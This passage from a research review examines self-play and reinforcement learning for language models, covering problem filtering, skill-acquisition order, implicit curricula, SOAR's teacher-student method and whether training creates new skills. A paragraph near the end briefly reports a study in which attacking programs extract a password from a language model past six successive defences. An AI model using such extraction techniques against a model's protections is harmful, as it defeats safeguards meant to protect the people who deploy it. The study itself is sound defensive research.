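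The 15-round run also shows that a lack of outside information cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell even though the run scored answers against known correct ones from outside the loop. Between the peak and the end, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct (pass@8) fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.64 to 1.41. The solver was losing solutions it could previously find. The inequality allows such losses but does not predict them, whereas narrow, repetitive practice would directly explain them.

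### Filtering the problems or grounding the reward

Self-play training can use an outside check to select problems or to reward answers. Pu and colleagues tested these uses separately in a loop like Absolute Zero's, where the solver predicts the output of Python programs. Their filter, like Absolute Zero's, admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They based the solver's reward on either the true output or agreement among its attempts. They repeated the test in a small invented language in which every working program has exactly one output.

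| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

The ranges cover two ways of rewarding the proposer. In Python, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the true output when the data was filtered. Without the filter, even rewarding the true output did not help, because the proposer wrote programs whose results depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than grounding the reward.

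Without the filter, the solver in the invented language stayed near its starting level if it learned from true outputs and fell well below it if it learned from agreement. This suggests a narrower conclusion, that whether training collapses depends on the reward when the problems are already sound. The filter also works by running code, so the agreement-based runs that succeeded in Python still relied on an outside check.

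Grounding only the proposer's reward can do harm. When the solver learned from agreement among its own attempts and there was no filter, training collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs than if it used the outputs the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts converge faster on one answer, whether or not it is correct.

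They also varied how strict the filter was, using agreement as the solver's reward. Accuracy was 0.674 with the strict filter, 0.668 when the filter admitted 5% of the failed programs, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. In the training data, problems appeared at a much lower rate, with the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rising from 0.16 to 0.44 at 5%. Even 5% may not be safe, because a run that switched to 5% after 150 strict steps scored only 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for the strict run.

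Self-play can plateau even when new problems must pass a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the problem pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had learned what it could from the problems already there. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

### What the remedies bring in from outside

Yu and colleagues do this with R-Few, which draws a small number of examples from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The examples appear in some of the proposer's prompts, and the solver trains on them alongside the generated questions. The table compares average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner was trained on the whole collection without self-play.

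| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A few thousand examples recover much of the benefit of the full collection, and with the larger model R-Few slightly exceeds it. Documents help about as much, and nobody has to write questions or answers. Fan and colleagues report that DARC, which also uses documents, matches General-Reasoner's overall average on the larger model. Absolute Zero scores lower than R-Zero here even though Python checks its answers. These checks make the labels more reliable but do not broaden the subject matter, and most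 of these benchmarks have little to do with code.

Developers can also partly control what the model learns by choosing the examples. When Yu and colleagues drew examples from a single subject, scores tended to rise most in that subject, and mathematics examples improved scores across the widest range of subjects.

These scores measure how much each method improves a model, but not how long the improvement lasts. R-Few kept the length and variety of its questions stable, but its solver trained for only 100 steps. R-Quest has stronger evidence of lasting progress, since it ran for ten rounds without collapsing. However, GPT-5.6-Sol labelled its validity examples before self-play began, and the solver practised on a small share of them in every round, so training always included some outside help.

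## When do language models acquire skills in a fixed order?

Language models acquire skills in a broadly similar order during pretraining. During reinforcement learning, they also tend to learn to solve easier problems before harder ones, even when nobody schedules the problems that way. These findings come from training without self-play, but self-play may follow similar patterns because it starts from the same kinds of model and often uses the same algorithms. Most of the evidence covers only the order in which skills appear, but a few experiments include removal tests, which can also show whether one skill depends on another.

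### The order of skills in pretraining

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They wrote 91 small tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running". The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", combine simple tasks. They tested ten models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on these tasks at about 20 points in each model's pretraining. They counted a skill as acquired at the first point where the model scored above 80%.

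The rank correlation between two models is 1 if they acquire the skills in exactly the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across all 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying text and resolving simple pronouns came early, followed by capitalizing letters, forming plurals and translating words. Multi-step arithmetic and the harder combinations of skills came late. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, even though one was trained mostly on ordinary language and the other on much more code.

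In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases, which Liu and colleagues call weak inversions, and before both parts in 3 cases, which they call strong inversions. The 54 cases can include ties, since two skills that appear between the same two saved versions of the model count as simultaneous.

All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, and task design may explain them. The simple task can use a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined tasks use single words. Some combined tasks also allow shortcuts. For example, a model can give the first letter of the Spanish for "hello" without translating, because "hola" also starts with h.

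The study therefore provides evidence that models learn the tasks in a certain order, but not that learning one task depends on learning another. Liu and colleagues say that the links between tasks describe how they built the tasks, not how a model performs them. A model could learn a combined task later just because the task is harder or appears less often in the training text.

The order is also much less consistent if a skill counts as acquired when a model reaches some share of its own best score. Suppose that share is one half. A weak model that never gets more than 10% of translations right would count as acquiring translation at 5% accuracy, while a strong one that eventually gets 90% right would do so at 45%. The weak model may pass its threshold very early without ever being able to translate. Across 36 pairs, the average correlation was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy,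 but 0.53 with a threshold of half the model's best score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold marks when a model can actually do a task, and that models share the order in which they reach this point. With a fixed threshold, some of the agreement may also come from different models failing the same hard tasks, because the researchers put all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its order.

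Earlier training can change when a model acquires these skills. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a small model on formal logical derivations before ordinary text, then tested it on 17 of the same tasks. This model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training. The other model also reached 80%, so the logic training sped up learning but was not necessary.

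### Why reinforcement learning starts with short problems

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, a model learns almost nothing from a problem until it can sometimes solve it. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting order of learning an implicit curriculum and develop a mathematical theory of it in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*.

In this theory, the model receives a starting state and L instructions, each of which changes the state. It has to apply them in sequence and give the final state, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. The model can already carry out any single instruction, but it has to learn which one to use at each step.

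Let D be the per-step margin, which is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Once the model rarely confuses one instruction with another, its success rate on an L-step problem is roughly

Dᴸ,

plus a small chance of reaching the right answer by luck. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to

Dᴸ(1 − D).

The first factor is small when the model rarely completes the whole chain, and the second is small when the model already gets nearly every step right, so has little left to learn.

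The table shows the case where D is 0.9. The last column applies the success rate to a group of eight attempts, as in GRPO, where a group with no successes provides no training signal.

| Steps (L) | Success rate | Relative learning signal | Chance of at least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.059 | over 99% |
| 15 | 21% | 0.021 | 84% |
| 35 | 2.5% | 0.0025 | 18% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 0.0009 | 7% |

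The real differences are larger, because D also varies with L. In a longer problem, the model has to pick the right instruction from a longer list, which lowers its margin at each step.

Huang and colleagues prove that if training starts with long problems alone, the training signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in the problem. Supervised fine-tuning can learn much longer problems because it corrects the model at every step. The obstacle is therefore that the reward arrives only at the end, rather than a limit on what the model can represent.

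When training mixes short and long problems, practice on the short ones helps with the long ones because both require the model to find the next instruction. If this practice raises D from 0.9 to 0.99, the success rate on a 45-step problem rises from 0.9% to 64%. The problems don't need to be ordered by length, because the long ones have almost no effect on the model until it can solve some of them.

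### Steady progress or long plateaus

Whether progress is steady depends on the gaps between difficulty levels. If the easiest problems have 5 steps and D is the same for every length, a model that solves 10% of 15-step problems solves about 46% of 5-step ones. It still fails on more than half of the 5-step problems, so they still provide a strong signal while the 15-step problems begin to provide their own. Huang and colleagues call this a relay.

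If the next problems have 35 steps, the model must solve about 72% of the 5-step problems before it solves 10% of the longer ones. If they have 500 steps, it must solve about 98% of the 5-step problems first. By then the model rarely fails the short problems, so it learns very little from them, and its accuracy on each step rises slowly. Its score on the long problems therefore stays near zero for a long time. Once its accuracy on each step is high enough, a small further increase raises that score sharply.

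The plateau theorem describes this for a series of lengths, each R times the one before. It measures the time between mastering one length (99% success) and making visible progress on the next (1% success). Let d be the number of possible states, η the size of each training step and M the longest length. C is a constant that reflects how reliably the model carries out a single instruction. If R becomes arbitrarily large as d grows, the plateau lasts for a number of updates proportional to

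(M/η) × d^(C−1),

ignoring logarithmic factors. If R stays below some fixed number, the plateau is shorter by a factor of at least about d^(C²/(C+R)). For example, if C is 4 and there are 100 states, this factor is 10,000 when R is 4 but only 100 when R is 12. The theorem describes very large d, so these figures illustrate the trend and do not predict any particular run. In both cases, the model masters the new length quickly once progress becomes visible.

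### Testing the theory

Huang and colleagues first tested this on a small network with 96 possible states. When they trained it on one length at a time, it learned 5-step problems but made almost no progress on those with 15 or 45 steps. When they mixed lengths 5, 15 and 45, it improved on each length in turn, from shortest to longest, with only short plateaus. When they mixed only 5 and 35, its score on 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout training. Since 35 steps should be easier than 45, the 15-step problems seem to have helped the network progress to longer ones.

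The next experiment trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, with difficulty measured by the number of digits. Each run lasted 1,000 training steps.

| Model | Digits in each number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 5 only | No correct answers throughout |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Each size improves soon after the one before |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 6, 9 | Long plateau, with no success at 9 digits |
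| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | Each size improves soon after the one before |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 10, 18 | Long plateau, with no success at 18 digits |

The smaller model gives the fairer comparison between close and wide spacing, because both of its mixtures go up to 9 digits. The larger model's widely spaced mixture also contains much harder problems than its closely spaced one.

The mixed runs show an order, and comparing them with the 5-digit run gives some evidence that harder skills depend on easier ones. The smaller model learned 5-digit multiplication when it also practised on shorter numbers, but not when it practised on 5-digit problems alone. It might have learned from those alone in a longer run, so the shorter problems may only have sped up learning. The larger model learned 5-digit and even 6-digit multiplication without easier problems, so whether a skill depends on easier practice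 can vary by model.

These results are weaker evidence of stages, because multiplying longer numbers extends an existing skill and is not clearly a new kind of behaviour. In the theory, problems also differ in difficulty only by their number of steps. Huang and colleagues point out that a harder problem in real use may instead require a rare skill, planning or search.

The structure of problems, as well as their length, can affect the order in which models learn to solve them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. During reinforcement learning, models mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, such as a + (b × (c − d)). These two examples are the same length, with four numbers and three operations each. The result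 is evidence only of the order, because the experiment did not test whether models needed practice on balanced expressions to learn nested ones.

### Training at the edge of competence

If very easy and very hard problems both teach little, reinforcement learning should extend a model's abilities most when the problems are just beyond what it can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using models small enough to train from scratch so that they knew exactly what data each had been trained on. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

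The main measure was pass@128 (at least one success in 128 attempts), and an answer counted only if every intermediate step was correct. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but did not improve pass@128, whatever range of problems it trained on. The base model could already solve these problems given enough attempts. On longer problems, training on those with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. The base model could occasionally solve problems in this range but almost never solved those with 17 to 20 operations.

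This may explain some of the disagreement about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Researchers who test it on familiar mathematics and coding problems may find only that the model becomes more reliable, because the base model already has the abilities those problems require. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves within several, and repeating the selection as the model improves. Rewarding a proposer for problems with intermediate solve rates is meant to automate this selection.

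A second experiment gives clearer evidence of dependence. Its problems used the same arithmetic in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. During pretraining, the model saw problems of all lengths in the first setting, but only two-operation problems in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

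This experiment works as a removal test, but what was missing was basic familiarity with a setting, which the model had to acquire before reinforcement learning began. The experiment doesn't show that skills acquired during reinforcement learning depend on one another.

### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as by reversing it or removing adjacent duplicate letters. Each had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model could not guess what the function did. The model then had to apply several functions in a row without seeing their definitions. For example, removing adjacent duplicates from "hello" and reversing the result gives "oleh".

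After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right, but less than 25% of two-function problems and almost none of the longer ones. Including two-function problems in the training raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. The tests used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning problems, so the model had learned something general about combining functions.

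The training method also mattered. When the model instead learned by imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems, its accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combined string problems, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. A model with the same string training but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely. This suggests that a model needs the basic skills as well as the ability to combine them, although some of the failure might instead come from unfamiliarity with the puzzle's format, which the basic training would also have taught.

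*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its problems are chains of calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. The model could do each calculation separately, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations improved it only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two.

The difference may come from the size of the first increase in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in the reinforcement learning, while the other experiment went straight to three-part problems. According to the theory of implicit curricula, the two-function problems could have provided the early successes that make longer ones learnable. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the problems in the two experiments also differ in other ways.

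Experiments on mathematics also suggest that practising skills separately is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills greatly improved each one, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that required two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs of problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

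Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, ran more direct removal tests using 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They first fine-tuned a model on three-function problems that together covered all 24. They then left eight functions, and every combination that used them, out of the reinforcement learning. On problems that required the missing functions, the resulting model was less accurate than one trained on the full set. Restoring combinations that used these functions recovered much of the loss, but restoring only single-function problems did not help much with longer combinations.

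Another test left four functions out of the fine-tuning but included them in the reinforcement learning. The final model's accuracy on new three-function combinations was 36%, compared with 55% when the fine-tuning covered every function. Later skill therefore depended only partly on earlier training, since reinforcement learning made up for some of what was missing.

### New kinds of steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a sequence of behaviours more distinct than applying three functions and then four. They trained a model from scratch on rules for replacing groups of letters, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce long strings to a single letter. The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to write out every basic step on harder problems. The reward depended on the final letter and the format,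 not on whether each step was valid.

At first, the model succeeded mainly by applying one rule at a time. From about 5,000 training iterations, it increasingly used "macros", which do several successive steps at once. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a". By about 12,500 iterations, macros were more common than basic steps. Later, the model began to combine independent steps, such as shortening two separate parts of a string at the same time.

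These strategies let the model solve problems that it couldn't solve before reinforcement learning. It had solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it could often solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

This sequence does better on the novelty test than longer multiplication, because a program can classify every step and show when a new kind becomes common. There is also some evidence that the new strategies depend on an earlier skill. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining, these strategies emerged only if the model had learned to organise basic steps into longer reductions. However, they did not test whether the later, parallel steps would still appear if macros could not form, so the order of those two strategies may have another cause. The pressure to find shortcuts came from a fixed limit on length,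 not from an opponent that had learned something new.

### Do the parts have to come first?

A model can learn the parts of a combined skill by practising the whole skill, without first learning each part separately. Kong and colleagues trained a model only on problems with three functions, in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then tested it on single functions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points over fine-tuning alone.

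Models can also learn to combine skills better by practising them together than by practising each one separately. Kong and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model and ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function problems. Accuracy on four-function problems rose from 4.8% to 14.8% after training on single functions, and to 42.6% after training on three-function problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

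This only works if the model can already solve some of the combined problems, as Kong and colleagues' model could after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Otherwise the model gets no reward, and training has to start with easier problems. The usual order, from parts to wholes, may therefore depend on which problems a model can solve first, and a model that starts with different abilities could learn the same skills in a different order.

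## Does language-model self-play go through dependent stages?

No experiment has yet shown that self-play takes a language model through dependent stages like those in hide-and-seek. The closest one shows only that a model can write easier problems that help a copy of itself learn harder ones. Even in that experiment, pretraining may already have supplied the skills, and self-play may just have made the model use them more often.

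### Applying the three tests

The table covers whether each behaviour is new in kind (novelty), whether behaviours appear in the same order across runs (order) and whether later behaviours need earlier ones (removal).

| Training | Novelty | Order | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Six distinct stages | Same order in repeated runs, clearest for the first four | Not tested stage by stage |
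| Competing with earlier answers (SPIN) | One example, partly reversed a round later | Not tested | Not tested |
| Proposer-solver loops | A few suggestive transcripts | Not tested | Only by freezing or removing the whole proposer |
| Formal mathematics | More theorems proved, but no new kind of step identified | Not tested | Only by removing all the target-related problems at once |
| Language games | Existing reasoning patterns became more common | Not tested | Not tested |

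The best candidate for a new kind of behaviour is the SPADE solver's switch to testing short guesses, but the evidence is a handful of selected transcripts.

Studies that repeat a training run usually report only total scores, which do not show which skills a model learned first or whether it kept them. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports three runs of a loop in which a model set its own tasks and an interpreter supplied the answers. The untrained model got none of an exam's 889 questions right. The models from the three runs got 38, 31 and 34 right after one generation of training, and 67, 83 and 59 after three. In the third generation, the models together got 103 questions right that they had previously missed, and missed 66 that they had previously got right.

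To find the order in which skills emerge, researchers would have to test separate skills at many points in a run, as Liu and colleagues did for pretraining about every 20 billion tokens. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) has some of the necessary records because it maintains a library of skills that it adds to, updates and prunes during training, but its reported diagnostics cover task difficulty, task variety and the number of skills in use.

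Outside self-play, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports experiments that withheld the training examples for one skill, such as judging king safety in chess, and returned them later. The model then learned the skill with less than 1% of the training data it would have needed from scratch, or 3–7.5% including a short warm-up without those examples. A model can therefore learn a skill late and quickly because of general progress rather than because of one particular earlier skill.

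### SOAR: rewarding a teacher for what its student learns

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write its own stepping stones to problems it almost never solves. The method, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a teacher (the proposer) and a student (the solver). The target problems come from MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench, three collections of competition mathematics. The researchers kept only the problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts, and set half aside for testing.

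The teacher never sees the target problems. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions, with answers.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten steps.
3. The copies attempt 64 target problems. The teacher's reward for a set is their average accuracy minus the original student's accuracy.
4. The copies are normally temporary. But if the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy that trained on the best set becomes the new student. This is a promotion.

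If the student solves one of the 64 target problems and the copies solve two on average, the reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. An average gain of less than one problem in 64 is therefore enough for a promotion, if the improvement lasts. Each run used 32 high-end GPUs for at least two days.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on the target problems and the 128 to 256 questions per run that had led to promotions. The table gives the share of test problems that each student solved at least once in 32 attempts. SOAR did not train its teachers on OlympiadBench, so that column tests whether questions written for the other collections also help on OlympiadBench.

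| Student's training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Target problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| With questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| With SOAR's questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6–12.0% |
| With 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

Extra computing did not close the gap. On MATH, making four times as many attempts at each target problem during training raised the score only to 12.4%. A student trained on SOAR's questions still solved only 1.7% of the MATH problems on a single attempt.

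The difficulty-based teacher had the same kind of reward as Absolute Zero's proposer. Its results varied widely, and questions from one of the three teachers trained this way led to little or no progress on any of the collections. Training on 128 questions from SOAR's teacher led to higher scores than training on 128 from the difficulty-based teacher, with 19.1% against 14.1% on MATH and 11.2% against 9.6% on HARP. The standard deviations on MATH were 3.7 and 7.5 points respectively, so SOAR's advantage over the difficulty-based teacher is less well established than its advantage over training on target problems alone.

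### Good questions with wrong answers

Most of the answers from SOAR's teacher were wrong. One problem was to solve x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y² for x, and the teacher gave the answer as 3, but the correct answer is x = 2y. Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge samples from each source and estimated the number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions.

| Source of questions | Well-posed | Correct answer | Distinct ideas |
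|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Teacher rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR's promoted questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

The SOAR paper concludes that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers. It is convincing that correct answers matter less, since students learned less from the teacher with the most correct answers than from SOAR's teacher. But that teacher's questions were almost as well-posed as SOAR's, so the variety of the questions better explains the difference between the two.

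Wrong labels may do less harm in SOAR than in R-Zero, where they reinforce the solver's most common mistake. In SOAR the teacher writes the label, and if none of the student's attempts match it, the attempts mostly get similar rewards, so training on them changes the student little.

### Did SOAR's stages depend on one another?

One HARP run looked somewhat like an autocurriculum. The teacher's reward rose between rounds 18 and 27, which led to a promotion, then fell because the old questions helped the improved student less. It rose again between rounds 80 and 86, which led to a second promotion. Over the same period, the teacher moved from word problems about gardens and coloured balls to short, equation-heavy questions in algebra and calculus.

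However, a promotion marks a higher score, which doesn't require a new kind of behaviour. The questions changed in what the teacher wrote, but nobody measured whether the student acquired algebraic skills only after mastering the word problems.

Sundaram and colleagues trained teachers without promotions, so the student returned to its starting point after every round. These teachers' questions helped new students less than questions from teachers trained with the full method. This is the closest thing to a removal test in language-model self-play, but it removes all of the student's accumulated progress, so it cannot isolate the effect of one stage.

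Another comparison suggests that the sequence may not have mattered much. On HARP, the promoted students, which had worked through the questions in stages, solved 11.8% of the test problems, while new students trained on the same questions mixed with target problems solved 12.3%. The new students had the advantage of practising on the target problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sequence. A better one would leave out the questions from the first promotion and check whether those from the second still helped.

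### New skills or more frequent ones?

The main rival explanation comes from research on ordinary RLVR. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

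Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from about 96% to 50%.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model had sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

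This argument also applies to SOAR. The model solves the MATH test problems 0.3% of the time on average, and a problem with that solve rate has about a 68% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. Many of the "unsolvable" problems were therefore probably solvable, but rarely. The base model's score also nearly doubled with each doubling of attempts, from 2.0% at 8 to 3.9% at 16 and 7.5% at 32. If that trend continued, the base model would match the SOAR-trained student's 18.9% after roughly 100 attempts. Sundaram and colleagues describe the teacher's training as sharpening, because the untrained teacher sometimes wrote equally useful questions, but they argue that the student still gained access to problems that direct training could not reach.

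Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared the pass@k of Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models with that of their base models. The self-play models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models did better with many. The loss at high k was not statistically significant, so self-play may narrow the range of problems a model can solve less than ordinary RLVR does. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of the generated problems helps.

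They also tested 800 of the proposer's problems from different points in training. Later problems were harder and led to longer answers. The model's outputs also became less random, and the change was larger when it solved problems than when it wrote them. These measurements show that the problems got harder, but they do not measure separate skills.

#### Can training reach answers the base model never gives?

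Chae and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that Absolute Zero cannot go beyond its base model. They treat each update as

πₜ₊₁(y|x) = πₜ(y|x) × wₜ(y,x) / Zₜ(x),

where πₜ(y|x) is the probability of answer y to problem x after t updates, wₜ is a weight that depends on the reward, and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an answer starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero.

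Real language models give every possible answer a nonzero probability, so the exact result rules out very little. In a second version, one update can multiply the total probability of very unlikely answers by at most a fixed factor, but this factor compounds. At 10% per update, it allows a 190-million-fold increase after 200 updates. The formula also treats the answers to each problem separately, whereas a real update changes parameters that all problems share. Practice on one problem can therefore make a correct answer to another more likely, even if the model has never produced that answer.

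Small improvements in familiar steps can also add up to what looks like a new skill. On a 100-step problem, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about one in 38,000 to 37%. In a test of 256 attempts, the problem would almost certainly appear unsolvable before training and solvable after it. Experiments outside self-play have found such changes, including a model that learned shortcuts for problems it had previously failed in 1,024 attempts. Whether the result counts as a new skill or an amplified one depends partly on how "new" is defined.

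If self-play only amplifies existing skills, the order in which they become common should depend largely on how often the base model already uses them, so it would differ between two base models with different strengths. If a later skill requires an earlier one, the order should be the same for both models.

### Starting from axioms alone

This dispute doesn't arise for an agent without pretraining. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) started with a randomly initialised language model and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The model, called Minimo, wrote conjectures and searched for their proofs. A grammar ensured that even its first random conjectures were well-formed.

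Few of those conjectures were provable, so Minimo also learned from failed searches. For example, it might derive 2 + 1 = 3 while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0. It kept that proof and treated 2 + 1 = 3 as though it had been the goal. Without this step, training drifted towards easy conjectures in all three areas.

Minimo trained for five rounds, with three random seeds. In group theory, the average proof of a generated conjecture grew from 2.67 to 5 steps, and the longest from 4 to 9. The agent also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an introductory game about arithmetic, neither of which it had trained on. Only the final agent proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m.

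Self-play can therefore create mathematical skill that pretraining did not supply, at least on a small scale. The evidence for stages is weaker, because longer proofs mostly use the same skills as shorter ones, and the results do not show whether separate skills appeared in the same order with every seed.

Minimo also could not use a theorem it had proved as a lemma in a later proof, which is the most obvious way for one piece of mathematics to depend on another. It carried over only what it had learned about searching. Its conjectures got harder mainly by getting longer. One of the last in group theory was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the element that leaves others unchanged. Poesia and colleagues think a growing library of results is necessary for discovering deeper theories.

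### Arms races between programs

Successive strategies can also appear in programs that a language model writes, while the model stays the same. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A program may scatter instructions that stop any opponent that runs them, copy itself to many places, or scan for an enemy before attacking. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified programs as part of an evolutionary search for one that could beat all the previous winners.

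Here, unlike in most proposer-solver loops, a new opponent changes which strategy is best. Programs evolved against one fixed opponent beat or drew with only 27.9% of 294 human-written programs on average. When the search continued against a growing list of past winners, the new programs became more general. Playing against up to ten past winners instead of only the latest reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

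Kumar and colleagues ran the process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written program. The winners' results against human-written programs became more alike across runs, although their code did not. But the convergence was weak, visible only in the average over many runs, and the runs could have reached similar strategies through different intermediate ones. Testing whether strategies appear in a consistent order would require classifying them and recording when each first appeared.

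*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) gives a clearer example of strategic dependence. In one of its games, an attacking program tries to extract a password from a language model. The attackers got through six increasingly strong defences, and the system then wrote patches for the weaknesses they found. A patch is worth writing only if the attack it blocks is possible. However, the improvements are in the programs, so neither experiment shows a language model acquiring skills in stages.

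### What a proposer cannot change

A typical proposer-solver loop has only half of the feedback that drives hide-and-seek. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the proposer writes planning problems and the solver turns them into equations and code. After each round, the system finds the problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, and rewards the proposer for writing problems with a similar structure. The solver's progress therefore changes which problems the proposer is rewarded for writing.

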